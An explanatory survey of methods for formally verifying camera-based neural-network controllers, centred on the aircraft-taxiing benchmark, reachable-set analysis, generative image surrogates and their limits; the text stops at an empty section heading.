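# Closed-loop verification of camera-based autonomous controllers: the case studies

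## How a camera-driven control loop works and why it is hard to prove safe

Closed-loop verification of a camera-based controller is the attempt to prove that a vehicle will stay out of danger when a neural network steers it from camera images. The published attempts concern aircraft that taxi or land, cars that keep a lane or brake for an obstacle, and small drones that follow a road. The word "verification" comes from computer science, where it means proving that an existing program satisfies a formal specification, a requirement written in an exact language (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). Such a proof covers every run that starts from a given set of conditions, including runs that nobody has tested.

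Much of the practical interest in the subject comes from aviation. Ground operations, including taxiing, account for more than 10% of commercial airplane fatalities, according to Boeing (2025). The company has tested automatic taxiing on a single-engine Cessna at a NASA site in California. Warwick reported in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing's demonstrations of machine-learning-based taxiing are part of a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to work out what regulators should require of such systems.

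### Once round the loop

Taxiing is a common benchmark, and its loop has few parts. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, study a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan that rolls at 5 meters per second down a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Two numbers make up its state: the crosstrack error *p*, which is the sideways distance from the centerline, and the heading error *θ*, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centerline. A camera on the right wing takes a picture. Software crops it, turns it gray and shrinks it to a grid of 8 by 16 pixels. A perception network converts those 128 brightness values into estimates of *p* and *θ*, and a one-line controller converts the estimates into a steering angle:

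*φ* = −0.74 *p* − 0.44 *θ*

The steering moves the aircraft to a new state, where the camera takes the next picture.

Suppose the aircraft is rolling parallel to the centerline, 5 meters to one side of it. If the network estimates the state correctly, the controller steers 3.7 degrees toward the center. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a version of the benchmark in which the controller holds each steering angle for one second. After that second, the aircraft has turned about 3.7 degrees and moved about 15 centimeters closer to the line, and a second correct estimate reduces the steering angle to about 2 degrees. If the network instead places the aircraft at 3 meters when it is at 5, the controller steers only 2.2 degrees. The aircraft then ends the second in a different position, so the camera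 takes a different picture. A perception error therefore affects the network's next input, and through it the next error. Engineers call a system with this kind of feedback a closed loop.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, write the whole loop as one formula:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *C*(*P*(*s*ₜ)))

Here *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, *P* is the camera, *C* is everything that turns an image into an action, and *f* is the vehicle's motion. A safety property of the loop constrains the whole sequence of states up to some horizon, for instance by requiring that no *s*ₜ lies beyond the edge of the runway.

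*Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (Katz, 2023) uses the example of two aircraft on conflicting courses to distinguish properties of the network alone from properties of the whole control loop. "If the other aircraft is above and both fly level, descend" is an open-loop property, because anyone can check it by comparing the network's inputs with its outputs. "The aircraft should not collide" is a closed-loop property, which depends on a series of commands and on where each command leaves the aircraft.

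### Network verifiers and reachable sets

Existing verification tools for neural networks check open-loop properties. A verifier takes a region of inputs *X* and a region of outputs *Y*, both with flat sides, such as boxes, and determines whether any input in *X* can produce an output in *Y*. Formally, it checks whether *x* ∈ *X* implies *f*(*x*) ∉ *Y*, where *f* is the network. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the tool as returning either a guarantee that the implication holds or a counterexample, which is an input in *X* whose output falls in *Y*. By repeating the check with different output limits, a user can also find the smallest and largest outputs over the whole input region.

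To analyze the closed loop, Katz and colleagues first consider a controller that receives the state directly, with no camera. They divide the state space into small boxes, called cells. For each cell, the verifier computes the range of steering angles the controller might choose there. The equations of motion then give a box of states the aircraft could be in one step later, and the analysis marks every cell that this box overlaps. Repeating the procedure from the marked cells gives the cells for the second step, and so on up to the horizon. At each step, the marked cells are guaranteed to contain the reachable set, which is the set of states the system can actually be in at that step.

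The computed sets usually overapproximate the states the system can reach. The calculation combines the largest heading in a cell with the largest steering angle in that cell, even if no single state has both. It also marks a whole cell as reachable when the box overlaps only a corner. The excess grows with the number of steps because each step starts from the enlarged set produced by the one before.

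This one-sided error makes the method sound. Suppose the runway's edge is 10 meters from the centerline and the computed set for some step spans 6 to 9.5 meters. The true set lies inside the computed one, so no run from the starting cell leaves the runway at that step, and if the same holds at every step, the cell is safe. If the computed set instead reaches 10.3 meters, a real run might go that far, or the farthest one might stop at 9.8 meters and the last half meter might be excess. The calculation cannot distinguish these cases, so Katz and colleagues label such cells inconclusive rather than unsafe.

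A finer analysis can sometimes settle undecided cells. Geng and colleagues separate two reasons why a cell stays undecided. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states. A loose cell has starting states that are all safe or all unsafe, but the computed set is too wide to show which. Tighter bounds cannot decide a mixed cell, so the analyst has to split it. An overapproximation can also prove failure if every trajectory that fits inside the computed sets violates the property, because those trajectories include all the real ones.

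Researchers usually show that a cell of starting states is unsafe by finding a run that fails. Such a run, or the starting conditions that lead to it, is called a counterexample, and the automated search for one is called falsification. Akinwande and colleagues begin their procedure with falsification, which takes little compute. They simulate many starting states from each cell and count the cell as falsified once one run enters the unsafe region. If no run fails, the cell remains undecided, because a failing run may start from a state they did not sample.

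### The undefined set of images

All of this works when the network's input is the state. A verifier needs an input region, which is easy to specify for two state variables, for example an offset between 4 and 4.2 meters and a heading between 0 and 0.5 degrees. With a camera in the loop, the input is an image, and the analyst has to specify which images the camera could produce at those states.

Part of the difficulty is the number of cells. Katz and colleagues divide each of the two state variables into 128 intervals, which makes 16,384 cells. For a tiny grayscale image of 128 pixels, dividing each pixel's range in half would make 2¹²⁸ cells, a 39-digit number. But a verifier can handle a single box in 128 dimensions, so the earlier method would still work if someone could specify the right box or collection of boxes for each state. Nobody can do this. Katz and colleagues observe that specifying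 the inputs for taxiing would require defining "all images in pixel space that look like a runway."

If the input region is too large, the verifier can find failures that would never occur in practice. A region that allows every pixel any brightness contains every possible runway picture, but nearly all of it is visual noise, on which the network may output anything. The verifier would return a noise image that no camera on a wing will ever record, together with a steering angle that drives the aircraft off the runway. If the region is too small, the proof leaves out pictures that do occur.

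The same state can also produce different images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, treat the camera as a map from a state to a probability distribution over images, because light, weather and temporary sensor faults can change the picture even when the aircraft has not moved. The distance the aircraft has already rolled is not part of the two-number state, but it affects whether the camera sees a painted dash of the centerline or the gap between two dashes. Akinwande and colleagues therefore give the camera a second input for everything in the environment that the state omits, and note that such a sensor "has no closed-form description." The short formula of Geng and colleagues has no such input, so it always produces the same image for a given state.

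A related gap is that the correct answer is not known for every image. In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues wanted to know whether a taxiing network's estimate stays within 1 meter of the true offset. They could not pose this question to a verifier for a region of images, because no formula gives the true offset across the region. Instead, they checked on a small network that the estimated offset stays within 10 meters, the limit of the runway, and proved this for 33 of 111 image sequences. A larger network from Boeing in the same study always meets this limit because its code cuts off any estimate beyond 10 meters. Both results concern only the estimate, so neither shows that the aircraft itself stays on the runway.

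### Robustness around single images

Much of the verification work on image networks starts from existing images, which avoids having to define the set of all images a camera could produce. It usually checks local robustness. A network is locally robust at a photograph *x* if changing each pixel by at most *δ* changes the output by less than *ε*. The input region is then a small box around a known image, which a verifier can handle.

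Julian and colleagues show how little this reveals about a run of many steps. Their controller, a small neural network, steered a taxiing aircraft in the X-Plane simulator. In 400 simulations under ordinary conditions, started from random positions, the aircraft was never much more than a meter from the centerline after 20 seconds. They then had a verifier compute, at every step, the pixel changes that would push the steering command furthest to each side, within the limit *δ* on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. A search program chose the side. The search found no way to force the aircraft off the taxiway with *δ* at 0.027, but with *δ* at 0.028 the aircraft left it after 26 steps.

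A thousandth of the brightness scale can hardly alter the network's response to any one picture by much, but it changed the outcome of the run. The order of the disturbances mattered as well. At a limit of 0.035, pushing the command the same way at every step did not get the aircraft off the taxiway, whereas the search succeeded by turning it right first and then sharply left. No certificate for a single image contains information of that kind. The mismatch also runs the other way: with *δ* at 0.02 the disturbances acted on every image and the aircraft never strayed more than 5 meters, so a network can be sensitive at each step and the loop can still tolerate it. (The results at 0.02 and 0.027 are failed searches, which do not rule out a failing sequence.)

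A verifier certifies robustness around particular photographs. The reachable-set calculation could include a bound on the output as a margin of error only if the bound held for every image the camera could deliver, and nobody can define that set of images. Small independent pixel changes also poorly represent what happens on an airfield. Katz and colleagues point out that they miss changes of lighting and skid marks, which alter many pixels together and by large amounts.

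### Ways round the obstacle

Researchers have dealt with the missing description in four ways. Katz and colleagues train an image generator, a network that produces plausible pictures for each state, and let the verifier analyze the generator and controller as one network with a handful of inputs. For simple scenes, such as a painted runway or a marked lane, others derive the image from the camera's geometry or from a rendered scene. Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and perception network with a table of error probabilities. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, sample conditions from a flight simulator and look for runs that fail. This can find counterexamples but cannot prove safety.

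A safety guarantee proved with a replacement for the camera applies to the real vehicle only as far as the replacement accurately represents the camera. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still described verification with a camera in the loop as a largely open problem, in contrast to verification of controllers that receive the state directly.

### The networks called TaxiNet

Many of the taxiing studies use the name TaxiNet, but for networks that differ greatly in size. The original is an experimental system that Boeing built for a program of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Its network has 24 layers, five of them convolutional (layers that apply the same small filter across the whole picture), and takes color images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. On 11,108 images from Boeing, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured an average error of about 1.2 meters in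 the offset and 7.9 degrees in the heading. Kadron and colleagues could not analyze this network with Marabou, a widely used verifier, because it did not support the network's convolutional layers or smoothly curved activation functions. They tried to train a simpler substitute on the same data but could not make it accurate enough.

A second group of networks comes from the University of California, Berkeley. Boeing gave the Berkeley team a version of TaxiNet without revealing which images it had used for training, so that the team would not know where to look for weaknesses. After the first experiments, Boeing disclosed the training parameters, and the team trained its own copy and repeated the experiments. The two rounds gave broadly the same findings, but all the numbers Fremont and colleagues published come from the Berkeley copy and from variants they later retrained on other images.

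Julian and colleagues at Stanford designed the small network with the 8 by 16 gray input with verification in mind. They start from a color image the same size as Boeing's, crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose, and divide the rest into 128 square blocks. From each block they keep only the average of its 16 brightest pixels, which preserves the painted lines. They then shift all the values so that the mean brightness is always 0.5, which makes the network less sensitive to lighting. The network has only 32 neurons in its hidden layers, all piecewise-linear, which is the kind verifiers handle best. Kadron and colleagues call the network TinyNet, and Akinwande and colleagues call it TinyTaxiNet.

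Results for one of these networks do not carry over to another. Katz and colleagues proved their taxiing result for the Stanford network, Fremont and colleagues reported failure rates for the Berkeley versions, and Păsăreanu and colleagues reported error probabilities for Boeing's 24-layer network. None of these studies proves that an aircraft using Boeing's network stays on the runway.

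## Stating the property, the vehicle's motion and the starting states

A proof about a taxiing aircraft needs an exact requirement, equations for how the aircraft moves, and a set of possible starting states. The published studies differ in these choices, so an aircraft that is "safe" in one may be unsafe in another.

### What "safe" meant in each study

Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Fremont and colleagues wrote this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time. With *p* for the crosstrack error, the requirement is

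□(|*p*| ≤ 1.5)

where the square means "at every moment". Many of their simulated runs started as far as 8 meters from the line, and such a run would break the rule immediately. For these they used a weaker version:

◇[0,10] □(|*p*| ≤ 1.5)

The aircraft must come within 1.5 meters in the first 10 seconds and stay within that distance for the rest of the 30-second run.

Others asked only that the aircraft stay on the pavement. Julian and colleagues counted a run as a failure when the aircraft was more than 10 meters from the center. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, used the same limit and added a second property, that the controller steers the aircraft toward the middle. Păsăreanu and colleagues got their limits from their industrial partner, and these reflect the dimensions of a taxiway. They allowed an offset of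 at most 8 meters and a heading error of at most 35 degrees, since an aircraft turned further is difficult to bring back.

| Study | Requirement | Starting states | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Within 1.5 m of the centerline by 10 s and from then on | Up to 8 m and 30° off | 30 s |
| Julian and colleagues | Never beyond 10 m | Up to 5 m and 20° off | 200 m of taxiing, about 40 s |
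| Akinwande and colleagues | Never beyond 10 m | Up to 10 m and 10° off | 16 s |
| Cai and colleagues | Convergence toward the middle | Up to 10 m and 10° off | Unlimited |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Probability of exceeding 8 m, and of exceeding 35° | On the centerline, heading straight | A chosen number of steps |

The same run can pass one requirement and fail another. Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 runs from random conditions. The aircraft met the 10-second requirement in 55.2% of them and left the runway in 9.1%. At least 35.7% of the runs therefore failed the 10-second requirement even though the aircraft stayed on the runway. The two versions of Boeing's requirement can also give different results. An aircraft that starts on the line, drifts out to 1.6 meters after 5 seconds and then returns for good fails the strict version and passes the weaker one.

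A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't distinguish a run that exceeds the limit by 10 centimeters from one that ends in the grass. Fremont and colleagues therefore computed robustness, which is positive when a run satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. For the strict version, robustness is 1.5 meters minus the largest offset during the run. Geng and colleagues use the same quantity in proofs, calculating the lowest and highest robustness that any trajectory could have inside the reachable sets computed for a cell of starting states. If the lowest value is not negative, every run from that cell satisfies the property.

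The way a study describes the state can also limit which requirements it can check. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) keeps the limits of 8 meters and 35 degrees but sorts the offset into five classes. The middle class runs from 1.6 meters left of the line to 1.6 meters right of it. An analysis built on these classes cannot check a limit of 1.5 meters, because an aircraft at 1.55 meters is in the same class as one exactly on the line.

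### Kinds of property and how long they hold

Most of these requirements cover only a bounded period of time. Akinwande and colleagues define the taxiing property over 320 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 16 seconds. At 5 meters per second, the aircraft travels 80 meters in that time, whereas Fremont and colleagues placed their starting points along 2,000 meters of runway. A proof over 16 seconds can be extended if every state the aircraft can be in at the end is in the set of starting states already proved safe, because the proof then applies again.

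To verify a property for unlimited time, an analyst looks for an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Cai and colleagues calculated the reachable cells step by step, with an image generator in place of the camera, starting from all offsets up to 10 meters and all headings up to 10 degrees. The sets shrank toward the middle of the runway and stopped changing after 22 seconds with two of the three methods and after 26 seconds with the third. Further calculation would only repeat the same cells, so the result has no time limit. The analyst also has to report the size of the final set, because a set 15 meters wide could be invariant without keeping the aircraft close to the line.

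Akinwande and colleagues define a reach-avoid property as one that requires the system to enter a goal set at some step within the horizon and never enter the unsafe set. For taxiing, they make the goal the whole state space, so only the avoid part has any effect. Reaching a goal is not enough to meet Boeing's 10-second requirement, because the aircraft must also remain there.

For emergency braking, Cai and colleagues require that the distance to the stopped vehicle not reach zero before the car's speed does. A controller that stops the car much too early satisfies this requirement. Geng and colleagues rule out such a controller by adding the goal that the car stop within a set distance of the vehicle ahead.

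Păsăreanu and colleagues use two formulas to ask how likely the aircraft is to ever exceed the offset limit or the heading limit, rather than asking for a guarantee that it never does. Their model moves the taxiing aircraft between a few discrete positions and ends each run after *N* steps. The result depends heavily on *N*, so a failure probability means little without it. If the chance of failure were 1 in 1,000 at every step, the chance of failing at some point would be about 3% over 30 steps and 63% over 1,000.

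### The kinematic taxiing model

The proofs for the small Stanford network use a kinematic model, which describes motion by geometry alone, without forces. Cai and colleagues give it as two equations:

*p*ₖ₊₁ = *p*ₖ + *v* Δ*t* sin *θ*ₖ

*θ*ₖ₊₁ = *θ*ₖ + (*v*/*L*) Δ*t* tan *φ*ₖ

The speed *v* is 5 meters per second, the distance *L* between the front and back wheels is 5 meters, and the time step Δ*t* is 0.05 seconds. The first equation moves the aircraft sideways according to its heading error *θ*. The second turns it according to the steering angle *φ*, which follows the benchmark's usual rule, with hats marking the network's estimates:

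*φ* = −0.74 *p̂* − 0.44 *θ̂*

Each steering command lasts one second, or 20 steps of motion.

If an aircraft is 4 meters from the centerline and points 5 degrees away from it, and the network estimates both numbers correctly, the steering angle is −2.96 − 2.20, or about −5.2 degrees. Since *v*/*L* equals 1 per second, the aircraft turns back at tan(5.2°) = 0.09 radians per second, or about 5.2 degrees per second. At first it is still moving outward at 5 × sin(5°) = 0.44 meters per second. After one second, it is almost parallel to the centerline and about 4.2 meters from it, so the offset has grown even though perception was perfect and the controller worked correctly.

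This calculation assumes that the control law takes and returns angles in degrees. Akinwande and colleagues list the heading error in radians, although they give its starting range in degrees. With radians in the control law, the same state would produce a steering angle of −3.0 radians, or −172 degrees. The tangent of that angle is positive, so the model would turn the aircraft further away from the line. The training data also suggest degrees, since the code page by Katz, Corso and Strong, *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, gives the labels of the runway images as crosstrack error in meters and heading error in degrees. The gains −0.74 and −0.44 are therefore meant for angles in degrees, and only the sines, tangents and turning rates need a conversion.

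In the simulator studies, Fremont and colleagues and Julian and colleagues used X-Plane instead of these equations to compute the aircraft's motion. Julian and colleagues' control law has different gains and produces a rudder command instead of a steering angle.

### Choosing the starting states

A guarantee covers only the starting states included in its proof. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) reviewed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines controlled by software. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often depended on restricted starting conditions, and they ask researchers to state that dependence explicitly. Starting states vary widely across the taxiing studies. Păsăreanu and colleagues, for example, start the aircraft on the centerline and heading straight, so their failure probabilities do not apply to an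 aircraft that has just turned onto the taxiway at an angle.

A wide starting set can include states from which the property will fail even with perfect perception. Suppose the aircraft starts 9.8 meters from the centerline and points 10 degrees outward, which is within the starting range that Akinwande and colleagues use. In the kinematic model with perfect perception, it moves out to about 10.2 meters before turning back. It is still 2.2 meters from the centerline after 10 seconds, comes within 1.5 meters about two seconds later, and settles near the centerline. This run violates the 10-meter limit and would miss Boeing's 10-second deadline, but it converges as the second property of Cai and colleagues requires.

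For this reason, an engineer would learn very little from a single verdict on the whole starting range, so analysts reach a separate verdict for each cell. Cai and colleagues' algorithm works backward to find all the cells they can guarantee to be safe.

Fremont and colleagues chose their starting range so that the aircraft could always reach the centerline within 10 seconds. To check this, they repeated the failing runs they had found, giving the controller the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the failures came from perception and not from an impossible task. Running the same test before a proof takes little effort, and it would have exposed the problem with the start at 9.8 meters.

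### What the motion model leaves out

The kinematic model keeps the speed constant. At 6 meters per second instead of 5, the same steering angle of 5.2 degrees would turn the aircraft at 6.2 degrees per second. Păsăreanu and colleagues also leave speed out of their model and say so. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark built on the Stanford taxiing controller, in which the aircraft still moves at a steady speed.

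The model also omits delay: the steering reaches its new angle the moment the camera takes a picture, although a real computer needs time to process the image and a real actuator needs time to move the wheel. If the wheel in the example at 4 meters stayed straight for the first 0.2 seconds, the aircraft would end the second pointing about 1 degree further outward and 8 centimeters farther from the line. One such lag is harmless, but a lag after every command makes the aircraft more likely to swing past the centerline.

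Finally, the kinematic model assumes no tire slip and no wind, so the aircraft always moves in the direction its wheels point. In practice, crosswind, varying grip on the runway and equipment failures can all make it hard for a pilot to keep an aircraft straight on the ground, according to *Advanced Pilot in the loop Control System for Aircraft Ground Handling*.

The usual way to cover such effects is a disturbance term. Akinwande and colleagues include one in their general formula for the loop, which in simplified form is

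*s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ + (*r*(*s*ₜ) + *ε*) Δ*t*, for any *ε* in *E*

Here *r* is the rate of change that the model predicts, including the effect of the steering, and *E* is a set of possible errors in that rate. A proof must hold for every *ε* in *E*, even if *ε* changes at each step in the worst possible way. For example, if *E* allows a sideways slide of up to 0.1 meters per second, the analysis widens the set of possible offsets by 5 millimeters on each side at every step.

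For taxiing, however, Akinwande and colleagues set *E* to zero. Cai and colleagues' equations have no such term, and in Păsăreanu and colleagues' discrete model, the aircraft's motion is deterministic once the controller has chosen an action. None of these three analyses bounds the difference between the modeled motion and that of a real aircraft.

How much this matters depends on the property. Suppose a crosswind pushes the aircraft sideways at a steady 0.1 meters per second. With perfect perception, the control law stops correcting when the aircraft points 1.1 degrees into the wind, and the aircraft then rolls about 0.7 meters from the centerline. That offset is a small part of the 10 meters to the runway's edge but almost half of the 1.5 meters Boeing allows.

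To include these effects, an analyst has to measure how far a real aircraft departs from the equations and choose *E* large enough to contain the differences. If *E* is too small, the proof does not cover the aircraft. If it is much too large, the reachable sets grow until the analysis can no longer prove anything. This method handles a delay poorly because the resulting error is the whole difference between the old steering command and the new one. Adding the current wheel angle to the state is more precise, but the analysis then has a third dimension to divide into cells.

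## Replacing the camera with a trained image generator in the taxiing proof

Once the vehicle's motion and starting states are written down, the camera is the only part of the taxiing loop without an equation. Katz and colleagues replaced it with a trained image generator and joined the generator to the steering network so that a verifier could analyze both as a single network. They presented the work at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference in 2021 and published a journal version in 2022. Cai and colleagues later reused both the generator and the grid of cells.

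### Building the generator

The training data are 10,000 pictures that the X-Plane simulator rendered along a 200-meter stretch of runway. Each picture is labeled with its crosstrack error and heading error and reduced to the usual 8 by 16 grayscale pixels.

The same offset and heading can produce different pictures, with a centerline dash in one and a gap in another, so the generator has two inputs besides the state. These numbers, called latent variables, have no meaning assigned in advance. During training, the generator learns to use them for differences between pictures that the state does not explain.

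Katz and colleagues trained it as a conditional generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks with opposed goals. The generator *G* turns a state *s* and random latent values *z* into a picture. The discriminator *D* takes a picture and a state, and estimates the probability that the picture is a real one from that state. In the standard form, training looks for

min over *G*, max over *D* of: E[log *D*(*x*, *s*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*s*, *z*), *s*))]

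where the first average runs over real pictures *x* and the second over generated ones. Because *D* also receives the state, it can reject a flawless runway picture that belongs to a different offset. That pushes the generator to get the geometry right as well as the general look.

Katz and colleagues' first generator was convolutional, the usual design for images, but it is hard to verify. It has 2.76 million parameters, according to Akinwande and colleagues, who retrained it from the published code. Katz and colleagues therefore made a smaller copy from fully connected layers with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They used the convolutional generator to produce images for many states and latent values, then trained the smaller network to reproduce them by ordinary supervised learning, since every input now had a correct output. The copy has 232,000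 parameters, about a twelfth as many.

The copying seems to have lost little accuracy. On 1,002 test pictures, Akinwande and colleagues measured a root-mean-square pixel error of 0.0414 for the convolutional generator and 0.0407 for the copy, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The comparison slightly favors the copy, because the generator it learned from was trained on the test pictures.

The last step was to feed the copy's 128 output pixels straight into the control network. The joined network has four inputs, the offset *p*, the heading error *θ* and the two latent variables, and from its output the control law gives a steering angle:

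*φ* = *g*(*p*, *θ*, *z*₁, *z*₂)

The pixels remain as a middle layer, but nobody has to specify which pixel values are possible at a given state, because the verifier computes them from the four inputs.

### One cell, step by step

According to Cai and colleagues, the grid covers offsets up to 11 meters and headings up to 30 degrees on either side. Dividing each range into 128 intervals gives 16,384 cells, each spanning 0.17 meters and 0.47 degrees. For each cell, the verifier has to find the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network can produce from any state in the cell and any latent values in their allowed range.

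The verifier finds the largest and smallest angles by branch and bound. For the largest, it computes an upper bound on the angle over the whole four-dimensional box of inputs. It also runs the network on one input from the box to get an angle the network actually produces. If the two numbers are far apart, it splits the box and repeats the procedure on each piece, discarding any piece whose bound is below an angle already found elsewhere. The search ends when the highest remaining bound and the largest angle found nearly agree. A second search finds the smallest angle the same way, using lower bounds, and the two searches per grid cell add up to 32,768.

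Take the cell with offsets from 4.98 to 5.16 meters and headings from 0 to 0.47 degrees, pointing slightly away from the centerline. With perfect perception, the steering angle would lie between −4.02 and −3.69 degrees. The network's estimates vary with the generated pictures, so the real range is wider. Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier returns −4.5 to −3.2 degrees. The aircraft holds its steering angle for one second, after which the kinematic model gives these ranges:

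| | Perfect perception | Assumed range |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | −4.02° to −3.69° | −4.5° to −3.2° |
| Heading after 1 s | −4.03° to −3.22° | −4.51° to −2.73° |
| Offset after 1 s | 4.82 m to 5.04 m | 4.80 m to 5.06 m |
| Cells touched | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 5 = 15 |

The cells touched are the successors of the starting cell. A steering uncertainty of about half a degree either way has more than doubled their number, mostly by widening the range of possible headings. In an example Cai and colleagues computed with this method, one cell had 18 successors after the first step and 55 after the second.

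The proof applies the full latent range to every cell at every step, so the successors cover every sequence of latent values. These include sequences the proof doesn't need to cover, in which the picture jumps between dash and gap in an order no real runway would produce.

### From successor lists to guarantees

Once every cell has its list of successors, the neural networks are no longer needed. The lists form a map of 16,384 cells with arrows between them, which Katz and colleagues used in two directions.

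To find out whether the aircraft can leave the runway, they worked backward. Let *N*(*c*) be the successors of cell *c*, and let *U*₀ contain every cell that reaches past 10 meters from the centerline. This includes the cells from 9.97 to 10.14 meters, which straddle the edge. The recursion then adds every cell with an arrow into the set:

*U*ₖ₊₁ = *U*ₖ ∪ {*c* : *N*(*c*) contains a cell of *U*ₖ}

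The grid is finite, so the set eventually stops growing. Once it does, every successor of a cell outside the set is also outside it. An aircraft that starts in such a cell therefore stays on the runway for as long as it taxis, provided the camera produces only images that the generator can produce.

This settled the starting states over most of the runway. The cells that stayed inconclusive are near the edge and have outward headings, as one would expect. Some of them are certainly unsafe. Even with perfect perception, an aircraft 9 meters from the centerline and pointing 20 degrees outward is at 10.1 meters one second later. At 15 degrees, it gets no farther than about 9.8 meters. Other cells may be inconclusive only because their successor boxes are too large.

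For the question of whether the aircraft settles near the centerline, they worked forward. *R*₀ contains the cells for offsets up to 10 meters and headings up to 10 degrees, and each later set collects the successors of the one before:

*R*ₖ₊₁ = the union of *N*(*c*) over all cells *c* in *R*ₖ

The sets contracted toward the middle of the runway and stopped changing after 16 seconds. The final set is therefore invariant, although an aircraft that starts near the edge may still leave the runway briefly before it converges.

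The 16-second figure depends on the calculation as much as on the aircraft. When Cai and colleagues reran the method with the same generator and grid, it converged only after 22 seconds. Looser bounds on the steering angles could cause such a delay. Their final set had 661 cells, or 4% of the grid, and their tighter methods made it considerably smaller. The result also depends on the fine grid. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, and starting offsets of at most 9 meters, the original method could no longer prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

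### Checking the generator against real pictures

All these results concern generated pictures. If the generator produces pictures that no camera would take, the only effect is that more cells are inconclusive. It is worse if the generator cannot produce a picture that the camera could take, because the steering angle for that picture may lie outside the computed range, in which case the proof does not cover the real aircraft.

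Katz and colleagues therefore measured recall, which is about missing pictures. For each training picture *x* they looked for the closest picture the generator can make:

*d*(*x*) = the smallest value of ‖*G*(*s*, *z*) − *x*‖ over the generator's inputs

Recall at a tolerance *r* is the share of training pictures with *d*(*x*) ≤ *r*. If the generator comes within *r* of 9,000 of the 10,000 pictures, recall at *r* is 0.9. In slides from a 2023 thesis defense, Katz plots recall against *r* for an earlier generator and the current one. A good generator's curve reaches 1 at a small *r*.

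The metric is good at detecting mode collapse, a common failure of adversarial training in which a generator produces only a few types of picture and ignores its latent inputs. Each picture may look convincing, so the discriminator has little basis for rejecting it, and a person looking through samples can miss the problem too. Katz and colleagues saw mode collapse in a small ReLU generator that they had trained adversarially from the start, instead of training it to copy a convolutional generator. Many training pictures had no close match among its outputs, so its recall was poor.

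Mode collapse is dangerous in a proof because it makes safety easier to verify. A generator that produces nearly the same image for every latent value yields narrow steering ranges, short successor lists and a large safe region. It would look like the better surrogate if the verification result were the only measure.

The recall metric uses the generator's training pictures, so high recall does not show how closely the generator can match a new one. At most 10,000 of the 16,384 cells can contain a training picture, so the generator has to interpolate from neighboring cells for at least 6,384. A match also helps the proof only if the generator produces it for roughly the right place on the runway. A generated picture that resembles a photograph taken at 5 meters does not help if the generator produces it only for an aircraft at 3 meters.

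### Why close pixels do not mean close steering

Perfect recall at a small tolerance would mean that every camera picture has a close match among the pictures generated for the same state. Showing that the control network steers almost the same way for both pictures would also require a bound on how much a small change in the pixels can change the steering, which the recall metric does not provide.

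Julian and colleagues steered the aircraft off the taxiway by changing each pixel by at most 0.028, which shows how strongly the controller can react to small changes in the image. The root mean square error of the pictures in that failing run was therefore also at most 0.028, whereas the copied generator's pictures have an average error of 0.0407. By this measure, the pictures in the failing run were closer to the camera's than the generator's are on average.

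The comparison makes the generator look a little worse than it is. Akinwande and colleagues set both latent variables to zero for their measurement, whereas the recall metric uses the best match, which will usually be closer. A generator's errors are also not chosen to do harm. When Julian and colleagues replaced the verifier with 5,000 random disturbances per step and used the most effective one, the aircraft stayed within 5 meters of the centerline even at a limit of 0.035. The effect of an error depends on which pixels are wrong and in which direction, and averaging the distance over 128 pixels discards that information.

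There is some evidence about which pixels this network is sensitive to. The damaging disturbances darkened the lines along the taxiway's edges, and they worked best while the aircraft was crossing the centerline in the gap between two dashes. When Julian and colleagues repeated the steering attack from other points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge only in runs where it crossed in a gap. A generator that blurred dashes and gaps into a faint continuous line might have a modest pixel error and still hide the situation in which the network is easiest to mislead.

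Geng and colleagues measured the mismatch on MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They trained two image generators without latent variables. They trained one only to match the camera's pictures, with extra weight on the pixels that affect the controller, and the other also to make the controller act as it does on the real picture. The picture-only generator had the lower mean squared pixel error (0.0023 against 0.0029), but it changed the controller's action by 0.248 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the other changed it by 0.018. In the closed loop, runs with the picture-only generator deviated from the real ones by about 3% of the state range, compared with 0.07% for runs with the other generator.

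Geng and colleagues conclude that a surrogate needs to match the camera only in how the controller responds to its pictures. This would be simple to test for the cell-based taxiing proof, which uses the generator only to find the smallest and largest steering angles in each cell. The test would run the control network on a real picture and check whether the resulting angle falls within the range for that picture's cell. The proof covers the picture if the angle is in range and misses it otherwise, however closely the generated pictures resemble it. Because the test checks only a sample of pictures, it could find gaps in the proof but could not show that there are none.

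### The cut in the latent range

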